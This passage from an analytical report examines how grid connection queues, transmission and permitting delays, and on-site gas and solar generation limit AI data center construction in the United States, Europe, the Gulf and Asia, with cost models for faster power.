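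In PJM's capacity auctions, power plants commit to being available in a future year, and electricity suppliers pay them to do so. These payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, according to Works in Progress. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers expected to open in 2027 and 2028. The next auction, in July 2026, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for the 2028–29 delivery year, while PJM's forecast of demand for that year had risen by roughly 2 GW, about four times as much.

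Connection rules are one likely reason for the weak response. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog, and resumed in 2026. The application window for the first cluster under the new process closed in April 2026. Before that window, developers who wanted to build because of the higher prices had no ordinary way into the queue, although PJM ran a one-time fast track for plants that would improve reliability.

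But an open queue would not have solved the problem in time, since Crosier and colleagues put the wait for new gas turbines at five to seven years. They also argue that investors have reason to hold back, because each new plant lowers the market price and so reduces the income from their existing plants. Once that loss outweighs the income from another plant, the owner stops building even though demand is still growing. This argument applies mainly to companies that already own many plants. A newcomer has no existing income to lose, but it still has to worry that its rivals will build.

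The difference in data center lead times is better evidence that local conditions matter. Developers in Dallas and Virginia buy transformers and cables from the same world market, so an equipment shortage alone cannot explain why the wait is 2.5 years in Dallas and seven in Virginia. Different rules may explain much of the gap. Texas already charges data centers for grid reinforcement and gives priority to those that bring their own generation, while PJM was still planning or discussing both measures when Song and colleagues compared the two regions.

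Virginia also has six times as many gigawatts of data centers as Dallas, and they are concentrated in one part of the state, so its spare transmission capacity has probably run out sooner. The gap of four and a half years is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the time Texas-style rules could save Virginia. The Texas figure may also be out of date, because it is hard to reconcile with a batch process that next opens for applications in mid-2027.

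Texas's connection rules got power plants built sooner, but data center developers expect to grow even faster. The state added about 23 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, yet ERCOT still forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028.

### Lines, transformers and permits

Song and colleagues estimate that a data center typically takes 18–36 months to build, compared with 5–10 years for the grid work. If both started in December 2026, the data center would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, and the new grid infrastructure between late 2031 and late 2036. Most of the transmission that will serve American data centers in 2030 must therefore already be under way.

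For Batch Zero, ERCOT expects to publish its transmission plan in fall 2027, but most of the large loads in its queue are expected to be operating by 2030 (ERCOT, 2026). That leaves about three years to build new lines, which usually takes at least five. Sites that depend on those lines will have to wait, accept a non-firm connection or generate their own power.

Permits account for part of the time it takes to build a major transmission line. A utility generally has to show state regulators that the line is necessary, win approval for a route and obtain rights from landowners. If the line crosses several states, each may decide separately. A route over federal land also requires a federal environmental review. Some of the years counted as building time therefore pass before construction begins, which makes it harder to separate delays caused by rules from delays caused by physical supply.

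Power plants also face permitting delays. In March 2026 the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, counted 59 GW of clean energy projects running an average of 19 months late, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026). The association, which lobbies for faster approvals, blamed connection times, supply constraints and regulatory barriers, but its count does not break down the delay by cause.

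Equipment is also scarce. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to IEA figures cited by Song and colleagues. As a result, some developers have finished data centers that they cannot connect. The IEA's timeline of bottlenecks, from Kauf's presentation, extends to six years. Its electrical delays overlap, since a site may need a transformer, a connection and a new line at once and must wait for whichever takes longest.

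According to Arshad, Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after about 25 years of little growth in demand. Congestion and other grid inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than in 2022, according to Works in Progress. Congestion occurs when full lines keep cheap power from reaching customers and operators have to run expensive local plants instead.

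Works in Progress also cites a survey in which power plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. This finding qualifies the essay's thesis, because auctions for queue positions could put the most valuable projects first, but the winning projects would still need new transmission lines. The essay's other proposal, to connect plants before the upgrades are complete, addresses this problem more directly.

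### Local opposition

A data center needs a site as well as a grid connection, and voters have become much less willing to approve one. On November 3, 2026, they rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Some local bodies have acted without a ballot. For example, a utility authority near Detroit suspended the water supply to one data center for 12 months, according to Song and colleagues.

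Higher electricity bills are a major grievance, and some evidence supports the complaint. Cornell University researchers, whose study Arshad summarizes, estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Across the four grids they examined, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth, or 38%. Regulators could weaken this objection by making data centers pay more, which would cost the companies little compared with their spending on chips.

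The votes probably overstate national opposition, since measures reach the ballot where people already object. Refusals do not reduce American computing capacity one for one, because a developer can often move to a friendlier county. But moving takes time, since a developer that loses its site usually has to request a new connection elsewhere. If the original utility studies loads one at a time, the developer's departure can also force new studies for projects still in its queue. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers are counting on.

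## Grid access in Europe, the Gulf and other Asian countries

Grid connections in Europe's main data center cities are no faster than in Virginia, where a developer can face a seven-year wait. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) puts the average wait at seven to ten years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Elsewhere in the European Union, it can be as short as two years.

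Those figures cover only the grid queue. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large developer needs 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to take a 100 MW AI data center from approval to its first running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average of two estimates, one for a site that waits for the grid and one for a site that starts on its own generators. In the United States, these are 30 months and 18 months respectively.

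The estimates leave out land permits and early planning, and outside the United States they are based on few projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in them. Their 39-month estimate for a grid-connected site in India relies mostly on two projects by the company Colt that took about three and a half years each. Colt opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

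In one financial model, a year's delay reduces the value of a 100 MW American site, worth about $10 billion over its life, by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. A company with chips and money therefore has good reason to choose the country where it can start soonest.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 22% in 2024 and 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Their 2025 use of 7,663 gigawatt-hours averages about 0.9 GW. EirGrid, which runs the Irish transmission grid, reports in its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) that data centers hold contracts for 2 GW, on an island with a peak demand of about 7.5 GW. Their electricity use could therefore grow a lot under existing contracts.

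EirGrid forecasts that contracted sites will bring the share to 31% by 2034, and The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports a projection of about 35% by 2035. These forecasts may be somewhat high. EirGrid's forecast starts from 9.4 TWh in 2025, but the statistics office measured 7.7 TWh. The two may define data centers differently, however.

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), set the current policy for connecting data centers in December 2025. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it requests. It must also cover at least 80% of its yearly demand with additional Irish renewable projects, which it has six years to get running. The grid operator then checks whether the proposed location has spare capacity.

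A new data center in Dublin cannot connect to the grid without a generator, which makes a new site there close to impossible. When a line short-circuits, nearby generators feed current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. Fault currents in Dublin are already so high that EirGrid cannot accept more generators on the 110 and 220 kilovolt networks until it has built more 400 kilovolt lines.

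Outside Dublin, EirGrid sees room for 50–100 MW each around Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150–300 MW in total. Developers have shown interest in another 6 GW. A single 300 MW AI campus would use up all the room around the three cities, and it would probably have to wait until the mid-2030s because many of the substations already have years of other work scheduled. EirGrid also makes new capacity conditional on a technical fix, because Irish data centers have cut their demand abruptly when the voltage fluctuated, which disturbs the frequency of a grid this small.

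The Dutch grid is short of capacity in more places. In 2025, more than 200 applicants were asking the transmission operator for about 38 GW, and about 14,000 were asking local grid companies for another 9 GW, according to *Grid connection*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May. Waits reach ten years in the most congested areas. When capacity becomes free, essential public services and projects that relieve congestion get priority, but data centers do not.

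Dutch authorities have also restricted data centers directly. Since 2024, national rules have barred new sites of 70 MW or more outside a few locations such as Eemshaven in the north, according to the research firm DC Byte. Amsterdam stopped accepting new data centers in April 2025, citing a lack of space, and planned to reconsider in 2030, according to NL Times (2025). Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped* gives a later date of 2035 and cites grid congestion. If space is part of the reason, new power lines alone would not reopen the city to new data centers.

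A site of several hundred megawatts may still be possible in the north, where large data centers remain legal and the grid has more spare capacity, though industrial growth is using it up. The transmission operator also sells a non-firm connection that guarantees power about 85% of the time.

### Britain

Britain's grid connection queue contains far more demand than the country could plausibly serve. Contracted offers to large users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. National demand peaked at 45 GW in February 2026. The National Energy System Operator, which runs the British grid, requested information about the queue and identified about 140 data centers totaling roughly 50 GW. Data center applications had reached 73 GW by July 2026, according to *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue*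 (2026), by the trade association techUK.

The operator also identified 71 data centers, totaling about 20 GW, with a financial commitment and a final investment decision. Even this figure is hard to accept as AI capacity, because 20 GW would cost about $670 billion at the cost per gigawatt of the Stargate campus in Abilene. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend roughly that much on computing clusters in all of 2026. The British investment decisions more likely cover land, buildings or a first phase.

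In Great Britain, some projects wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. Large users have only had to show that they are ready to connect, whereas power plants must also show that the system needs them. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a commitment fee for data centers and milestones to manage their places in the queue (*Curate*, 2026). Like Texas's Batch Zero, these measures are meant to deter speculative projects.

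A fee should remove developers who have no real plans to build, which would shorten the wait for those behind them, but it would not add any power lines. If all 20 GW of committed projects stayed, they would still equal 44% of the country's peak demand.

Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of Britain. The wait can be very long for a large site outside the best locations. Developers expect a 720 MW data center in Northumberland to start operating in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to planning documents cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

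Clusters of data centers along the M4 motorway in West London took so much of the local grid's capacity that, from 2022, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for electricity. Marciniak (2026) describes the case in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, drawing on a London Assembly report. Population growth and electrification also contributed to the shortage, but the grid companies allocated capacity in order of application, so homes waited behind data centers that had applied earlier.

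Electricity prices may deter AI developers in Britain more than the wait for a grid connection does. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. In the Carnegie model, the loss in a site's value rises in proportion to the electricity price, so tripling the price would reduce the value of a 100 MW site by roughly $880 million, while Britain's extra ten months of waiting would reduce it by about $500 million. The model's general finding that speed matters more than the cost of power may therefore not hold for Britain.

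### Where European power is easier to get

Connecting a data centre to the grid takes about three years in Italy, but up to 13 for the slowest projects in the old hubs, according to research by the think tank Ember reported in The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025). Ember's *Grids for data centres* finds that the Nordic countries have some of Europe's lowest grid congestion and describes the French grid as relatively unconstrained.

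Planning explains part of the difference. Denmark's grid operator was building high-voltage substations for data centers as early as 2017, before most customers arrived, and Danish data center capacity has grown by 26% a year over five years. Ember expects growth to slow to 12% a year as the grid fills up in key zones. Belgium's grid may fill up too. Its operators planned ahead for data centers, and developers who could not connect in Germany and the Netherlands then turned to Belgium. The operators have raised concerns about the number of applications in Flanders.

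The IEA expects Spain to become a new data center hub, with planned projects averaging seven times the size of existing ones. If developers built them all, data center demand would equal about 10% of Spain's peak demand. Ember cites projections that Portugal's data centers will use three to five times as much electricity in 2035 as in 2024.

AI companies are already choosing some of these places. Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, invested in data centers in France and Sweden in early 2026. France has set aside sites that are ready for large projects, and Europe 2031 forecasts that it will have about four times Germany's AI capacity by 2031. Yet the IEA finds that most announced European data center capacity is planned for the existing hubs, despite their grid queues. Many developers must still think that being near customers and other networks is worth a long wait, though this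 is probably less true for AI training than for ordinary cloud services.

### How much of Europe's gap is due to power

Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That campus had about 1 GW of IT power in November 2026. Europe 2031's higher count, about 2 GW in Europe by the end of the year, includes sites as small as 10 MW and others that were due to open during the year. On either count, Europe is far behind the United States. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

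The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Europe would gain from faster grid expansion. Planned European projects equal about 130% of installed data center capacity, but the agency expects capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030, partly because of grid congestion. If every project were built on time, Europe would have about 2.3 times its present capacity instead of 1.7 times, or about a third more. If AI capacity rose by the same proportion, the EU's share would increase from under 5% to under 7%. The EU would still miss its target of tripling data center capacity within five to seven years.

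This test probably understates the effect of power, since developers may never announce projects in places where they expect to wait ten years. But on the IEA's forecast, nearly half of the planned capacity would miss 2030 for all reasons combined. The agency thinks grid constraints could delay about 20% of planned capacity worldwide, as cited in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Europe seems to have both a worse grid problem than most regions and a shortage of projects.

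The EU's program for large AI sites stalled before any site was connected to the grid. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories". A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building. The Abilene campus also received its first chips in June 2025, and by that December it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

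### The Gulf

At 22 months, the UAE is the fastest of the ten countries in the Carnegie study, but that figure depends largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in mid-2025. Epoch AI expects them to complete the first phase, with 1.4 GW of power, in January 2028, or in the third quarter of 2027 if all goes well. Two and a half years for 1.4 GW would be very fast by European standards. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such rapid growth could make the Emirati grid less reliable if planners do not reinforce it in time.

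The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has added risks largely unrelated to electricity supply. It disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle imported construction materials, and some developers changed their rules for on-site work. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and in March the country's state news agency claimed that the military had targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain.

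Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled two outcomes in June 2026, neither of which is part of the 22-month estimate:

- In a short war, projects slip by six months, construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. A site in the UAE is then worth 1.7% less than an American one.
- In a long war, the delay is a year, those construction costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE drops from first place to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

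The insurance assumptions look low. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, a premium of 0.5% of capital spending would insure only a tenth of the investment. Developers could leave most of a site uninsured, but lenders might not accept that.

The Gulf's large projects also depend on chip supply. They plan to use American chips, so the American government can leave a finished, powered site without chips by refusing export licenses. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" would have based each country's access to advanced chips partly on its security relationship with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss a more durable version that would steer chips toward democracies, which would put the Gulf states at a disadvantage however quickly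 they can supply power.

Saudi Arabia would have to run large AI sites mostly on gas and oil for now. It adds roughly 2 GW of solar each year. Assuming those panels average 25% of capacity and batteries store the surplus, they can supply about 0.5 GW around the clock, half of what a 1 GW campus needs at full load.

### India, South Korea and Japan

India's main obstacle is moving power to where data centers need it. The country is adding power plants quickly, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that expanding transmission between states is difficult. India ranks fifth in their comparison and would rise to second, ahead of the United States, if its projects took a year less. A planned tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centers might have a similar effect, but the government had not put it into force by June 2026.

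South Korea has no publicly known major AI data center. Its grid upgrades often run late, which helps explain the 40-month estimate. Demand does not seem to be lacking. Renting AI chips from Amazon or Google costs 23% more there, while prices in most of the other countries studied are within about 10% of one another. The high prices suggest that customers want more computing than local sites can supply, though they could also reflect higher costs.

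Japan scores low on Chen and colleagues' stress index, so it probably has enough generation for the data centers now planned. But a national score is a poor guide to the wait for a grid connection near Tokyo, where a full substation could delay a project, as happens in Frankfurt.

### Where power stops funded projects

In this table, the waits for the Netherlands, Britain and Italy cover only the grid connection, while those for France, Finland, the UAE, India and South Korea cover the time from approval until the first chips are running.

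| Place | Wait | Data center share of electricity | Capacity operating or planned | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Until the mid-2030s for most new sites | 23% (2025) | 2 GW contracted, all data centers | Full grid around Dublin |
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years | 7% (2024) | About 0.2 GW under construction, all data centers | Congestion and bans on large sites |
| Britain | Up to 8 years | 4% (2024) | 20 GW reported as committed, 73 GW in the queue | Speculative queue, missing lines, high prices |
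| Germany | 7–10 years in Frankfurt, 42 months for a typical AI project | 4% (2024) | About 2 GW of AI capacity by 2031 | Congested grid |
| France | About 2–3 years | 2% (2024) | About 8 GW of AI capacity by 2031 | Few large AI projects so far |
| Finland | About 2–3 years | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | None as severe as in the old hubs |
| Italy | About 3 years | No comparable figure | No major AI site operating | Little demand from AI companies |
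| UAE | 22 months | No comparable figure | 1.4 GW due by January 2028 | War risk and chip licenses |
| India | 39 months on the grid | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Transmission between states |
| South Korea | 40 months | No comparable figure | No major AI site operating | Late grid upgrades |

Limited grid access clearly holds back even well-funded builders in the old European hubs. Amazon has chips and money, but it faces waits of up to seven years to connect new European sites to the grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays*. Pamela McDougall, who heads energy markets for Amazon's cloud business in the region, told Reuters that connection times have become one of the biggest factors in the company's decisions. Amazon has an interest in emphasizing delays because it wants faster connections, but the waits it describes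 match the IEA's figures.

Italy is the best evidence that power alone does not attract AI data centers. Its three-year wait for a grid connection is less than half the average in the old hubs, but as of June 2026 it had no major concentration of AI chips in operation. France had available power and government support, but its gigawatt-scale projects will at best match what American companies built years earlier. Neither country needs local customers to fill a data center, because it can train models for users anywhere. But too few companies with chips and money have preferred either country to Texas.

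Governments that want more computing capacity may therefore add more by increasing demand than by subsidizing data centers. In the Carnegie model, changes in revenue affect a site's value more than location or costs do, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that subsidizing AI users may be more useful than subsidizing builders. But the model uses the same revenue for every country, so it cannot be used to identify which countries have too few paying customers.

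## Whether on-site generation can replace a grid connection

Most developers who plan to generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection are in the United States, where gas is cheap. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), reports that developers plan more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide, with only about 13 GW outside the United States. It estimates that reliable on-site gas power would cost $190–300 per megawatt-hour in Europe, where industrial users pay about $150 for grid power.

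### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial gas turbines are about the same size but simpler and slower to start. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity chemically, without burning it. The largest turbines usually go into combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to run a second, steam-driven turbine. These plants use the least fuel per unit of electricity but take the longest to build.

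Most of the gas figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis report by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025). The solar figure comes from Newkirk and colleagues.

| Option | Delivery | Installation | Cost per kilowatt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | Full order books |
| Industrial gas turbine | 12–36 months | Weeks | $1,500–1,800 | Full order books |
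| Reciprocating engine | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months, less for small engines | $1,700–2,000 | Hundreds of units to maintain |
| Fuel cell | No comparable figure | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 | Cells last 5–6 years |
| Large combined-cycle plant | After 2030 for new orders | 24–30 months | No comparable figure | Slowest to build |
| Solar with batteries | 24 months in all | Included | No comparable figure | Long cloudy spells |

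Buyers often take whatever can arrive on time. Meta's 200 MW plant in Ohio combines 15 turbines of three models with 15 engines.

### Why a site needs spare units

The American grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time over the past decade, or all but about six hours a year. A single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time, because it breaks down and needs maintenance. An on-site plant therefore needs spare turbines to be as reliable as the grid.

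Suppose a site needs seven equal turbines to run at full load and installs ten, which is 43% more capacity than it needs. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least seven will be available 99.9% of the time, close to the reliability of the grid. If each is available only 85% of the time, the site could run at full load just 95% of the time.

Spencer and Singh estimate that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3–1.7 GW of on-site plants. Meta's Ohio plant has a ratio in that range, with 306 MW for a 200 MW load. One gas pipeline failure can stop all the turbines, including the spares, so a site may also need a second pipeline, stored fuel or diesel generators.

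SemiAnalysis describes one large project with a much smaller reserve. In Shackelford County, Texas, the supplier VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of small engines for a campus with 1.4 GW of IT power. Engine capacity exceeds IT power by 64%, and Pandey and colleagues attribute most of that excess to cooling on the hottest days and only 10–17% to spare engines. Small engines help keep the reserve small because each failure removes little capacity. Some AI developers also accept more interruptions than an ordinary data center would, particularly for training, which they can pause and resume.

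### xAI in Memphis

On-site power can save a lot of time, as it did at the Memphis site that xAI opened in 2024. Works in Progress reports that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Newkirk and colleagues allow 131 MW for 100,000 H100s. At that rate, 8 MW would have run about 6,000 of the first cluster's 100,000 chips.

xAI avoided the wait for new equipment by leasing turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and using 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid. Once a 150 MW grid connection was ready, with 150 MW of batteries as backup, xAI scaled down its on-site generation. The turbines had served as "bridge power", a temporary supply that lets a data center open before its grid connection arrives.

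xAI found it harder than expected to run its chips on turbines. The chips in a training run start and stop work together, so their power demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI added batteries to absorb them. Other builders will face the same problem, because on-site gas plants cannot always follow rapid swings in AI demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

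xAI put the data center for its second campus, Colossus 2, in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run as temporary units for up to 12 months without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install the same amount.

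Few companies can copy all of this. Rental turbines are in limited supply, and federal rules now restrict temporary ones more tightly. Portable engines can still run for up to a year without a stationary-source permit, but a January 2026 rule confirmed that turbines of any substantial size must meet a federal emission standard.

### How much a faster start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues compare on-site power with the grid by adding the value of the computing lost during the wait to the cost of energy. For each year *t* before a site opens, the value of lost computing (VLC) is:

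> VLC(t) = idle hours × number of chips × rental price per chip-hour

They add this to the construction cost (C_cap) and operating cost (C_op) in each year, and divide by the energy delivered (E), to get a speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour:

> speed-adjusted cost = Σ [C_cap(t) + C_op(t) + VLC(t)] ÷ (1 + r)^(t+0.5), divided by Σ E(t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t+0.5)

The calculation uses a discount rate of 7%, so costs and energy in later years count for less. It uses $2.40 as the value of an hour of one H100, based on a market rental price from May 2025. Solar with batteries takes 24 months to build. A gas plant takes about four years, because the turbines take three years to arrive and almost a third of the construction can't start until they do. Grid connections take 2.5–5 years, depending on the state. The grid figures are waiting times for power plants, because comparable figures for data centers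 do not exist.

The grid usually has the lowest cost before adjustment. After adjustment, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of the modeled locations across the continental United States, and the grid is cheapest in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The winning solar design runs on direct current (DC) from panel to chip. Because it needs no inverters, its energy costs 18% less on average than an alternating current (AC) system's.

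One of the paper's examples is a site with 100,000 chips in the Permian Basin of West Texas. A year without power costs the site $2.1 billion (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per chip-hour). The DC solar system supplies energy at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, and the AC version at $0.33. By the paper's estimate, choosing DC saves $570 million over the life of the site, which implies about 9.2 billion kilowatt-hours after discounting.

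The paper gives no adjusted cost for this site, but its inputs are enough to estimate one. The grid column below uses the paper's Houston price of 5.5 cents and its three-year wait for eastern Texas. Both options run until the end of year 27.

| Per kilowatt-hour | DC solar with batteries | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 years | 3 years |
| Energy | $0.27 | $0.055 |
| Lost computing | $0.43 | $0.67 |
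| Speed-adjusted cost | $0.70 | $0.73 |

Solar wins by about 3 cents, although its energy costs five times as much. The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The value of a chip-hour.** Below about $2.10, the grid wins. At $1.00, solar costs $0.45 and the grid $0.34, while at $4.00 they cost $0.98 and $1.18.
- **DC equipment.** With the AC system, the solar site would cost $0.76 and lose to the grid. Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market.
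- **Ranking by cost per kilowatt-hour.** A site that opens late delivers less energy, which raises its unit cost further. By total discounted cost, including lost computing, the grid is slightly cheaper, at $6.2 billion against $6.4 billion. Solar would then need a chip-hour value of about $2.70 to win.

Solar and the grid are close in cost in western Texas because grid power there is cheap and the wait for a connection is short. Across the country, the two cost the same at a median value of $1.61 per chip-hour, so the value of a chip-hour would have to fall by a third before the grid became cheaper in half of all locations.

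Newkirk and colleagues call $2.40 a floor, because a company that earned less from its own chips could rent them out. But a company that waits to buy chips until the site has power also delays paying for them, so it loses less than the full rent. Pandey and colleagues estimate an AI cloud company's annual revenue at $10–12 billion per gigawatt. At the load in the example, this is roughly $1.50–1.80 per H100-hour, close to the national break-even point.

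AI developers that sell access to their own models may earn far more. Holbrook and colleagues write that revenue can reach $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. This figure can only apply to the highest-earning chips, because at that rate the 21 GW of American data centers that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026 would earn $2.1 trillion a year.

Like the Carnegie model, the 85% result suggests that a faster start can be worth more than cheap power, but it is weak evidence that developers will choose solar. It comes from counting locations on a map, many of them far from any planned data center, and leaves out any delay from buying hundreds or thousands of acres. Solar costs also depend more on the longest cloudy spell than on average sunshine. Power would cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at a site in Colorado and $0.61 at one in foggy northern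 California, even though the two get nearly the same yearly sunlight.

The cheapest designs leave the chips without full power for up to 1% of the year, or 88 hours. The most similar working system, run by Crusoe and Redwood Materials in Nevada, has 12 MW of solar panels and used electric-car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. A 100,000-chip site would need a system more than ten times as large.

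### Turbine orders and waits

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of orders, which implies a world total of about 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can produce 50–60 GW a year, so that year's orders would take them more than two years to fill. Waits for a turbine have reached five years or more.

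Data centers account for only part of the demand for turbines. Spencer and Singh could link about 10% of American orders directly to data centers. Another 24 GW went to states where data center demand is already high or growing fast, mostly for plants that will serve the grid. On-site and grid plants compete for the same turbines, so an AI company's order can slow the next grid connection.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy 30 GW a year between 2028 and 2030, both without enlarging their factories. They are cautious because an earlier boom did not last. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, but between 2017 and 2022 annual output at each company fell below 10 GW. A larger expansion would also need more turbine blades, which only four specialist firms supply in the West.

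Some buyers now resell their places in line for turbines. In one sale, the price was 16% above the original order price, or 46% above it after all costs. Some of the sellers had ordered turbines without having a site, so order books are a less reliable guide to future plants.

Engines and fuel cells are easier to get than large turbines because utilities buy fewer of them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. A shortage of large turbines therefore limits on-site power less than it limits new gas plants for the grid.

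### Gas supply and air permits

The United States has plenty of natural gas, but a site needs a pipeline and a contract that guarantees delivery. In Texas, a developer can build a short pipeline with approval mainly from one state agency. Elsewhere, the process can take much longer. In Louisiana, for example, a 13-mile line for power plants that will serve a Meta campus should take 19 months from application to operation.

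Contracts are better evidence than permits of which projects are serious. The Nexus campus in Hubbard, Texas, has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation but has contracted enough gas for about 750 MW.

Air permits limit a plant's size and location. Under federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually faces a full review, which can add years. A plant emitting 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour reaches that threshold at about 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same equipment would reach at about 26 MW.

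Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus that Oracle is developing in New Mexico, has struggled to get permits for on-site generation. Its developer split the power supply into two turbine plants and proposed to cap one at 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The state replied that it could not enforce a cap so close to the limit. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceedings.

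The campus's gas pipeline was due in August 2026, but no route had been approved by then. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027, although SemiAnalysis had earlier moved its forecast for the campus's first power to 2029. Fuel cells reduced the pollution problem, but they still need gas from the pipeline.

### Two forecasts of on-site capacity

The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. After subtracting spare units, Spencer and Singh estimate that these plants could serve 9–20 GW of demand. They expect on-site projects to cover 6–13% of the growth in American data center capacity.

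Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis suggest that the United States could have over 40 GW of data centers with on-site power by 2028, and they expect such sites to make up well over half of new capacity from that year on.

Different assumptions about spare units explain little of this gap. With a reserve of only 17%, the IEA's 27 GW would serve 23 GW of demand instead of 20 GW. The forecasts for total demand matter much more. SemiAnalysis estimates on-site power by subtracting the most the grid can supply from total demand, so a modest percentage error in demand produces a large one in on-site power. If American additions grew steadily between its forecasts for 2026 and 2030, they would reach about 42 GW in 2028. If the grid could serve 20 GW of that, on-site plants would have to serve the other 22 GW, but only about 9 GW if demand were 30% lower.

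The forecasts also differ on how many planned projects developers will complete. Lists of proposals vary too much to settle this. For example, Kauf's slides show an American pipeline of 47 GW, about half the total in the IEA report they accompany.

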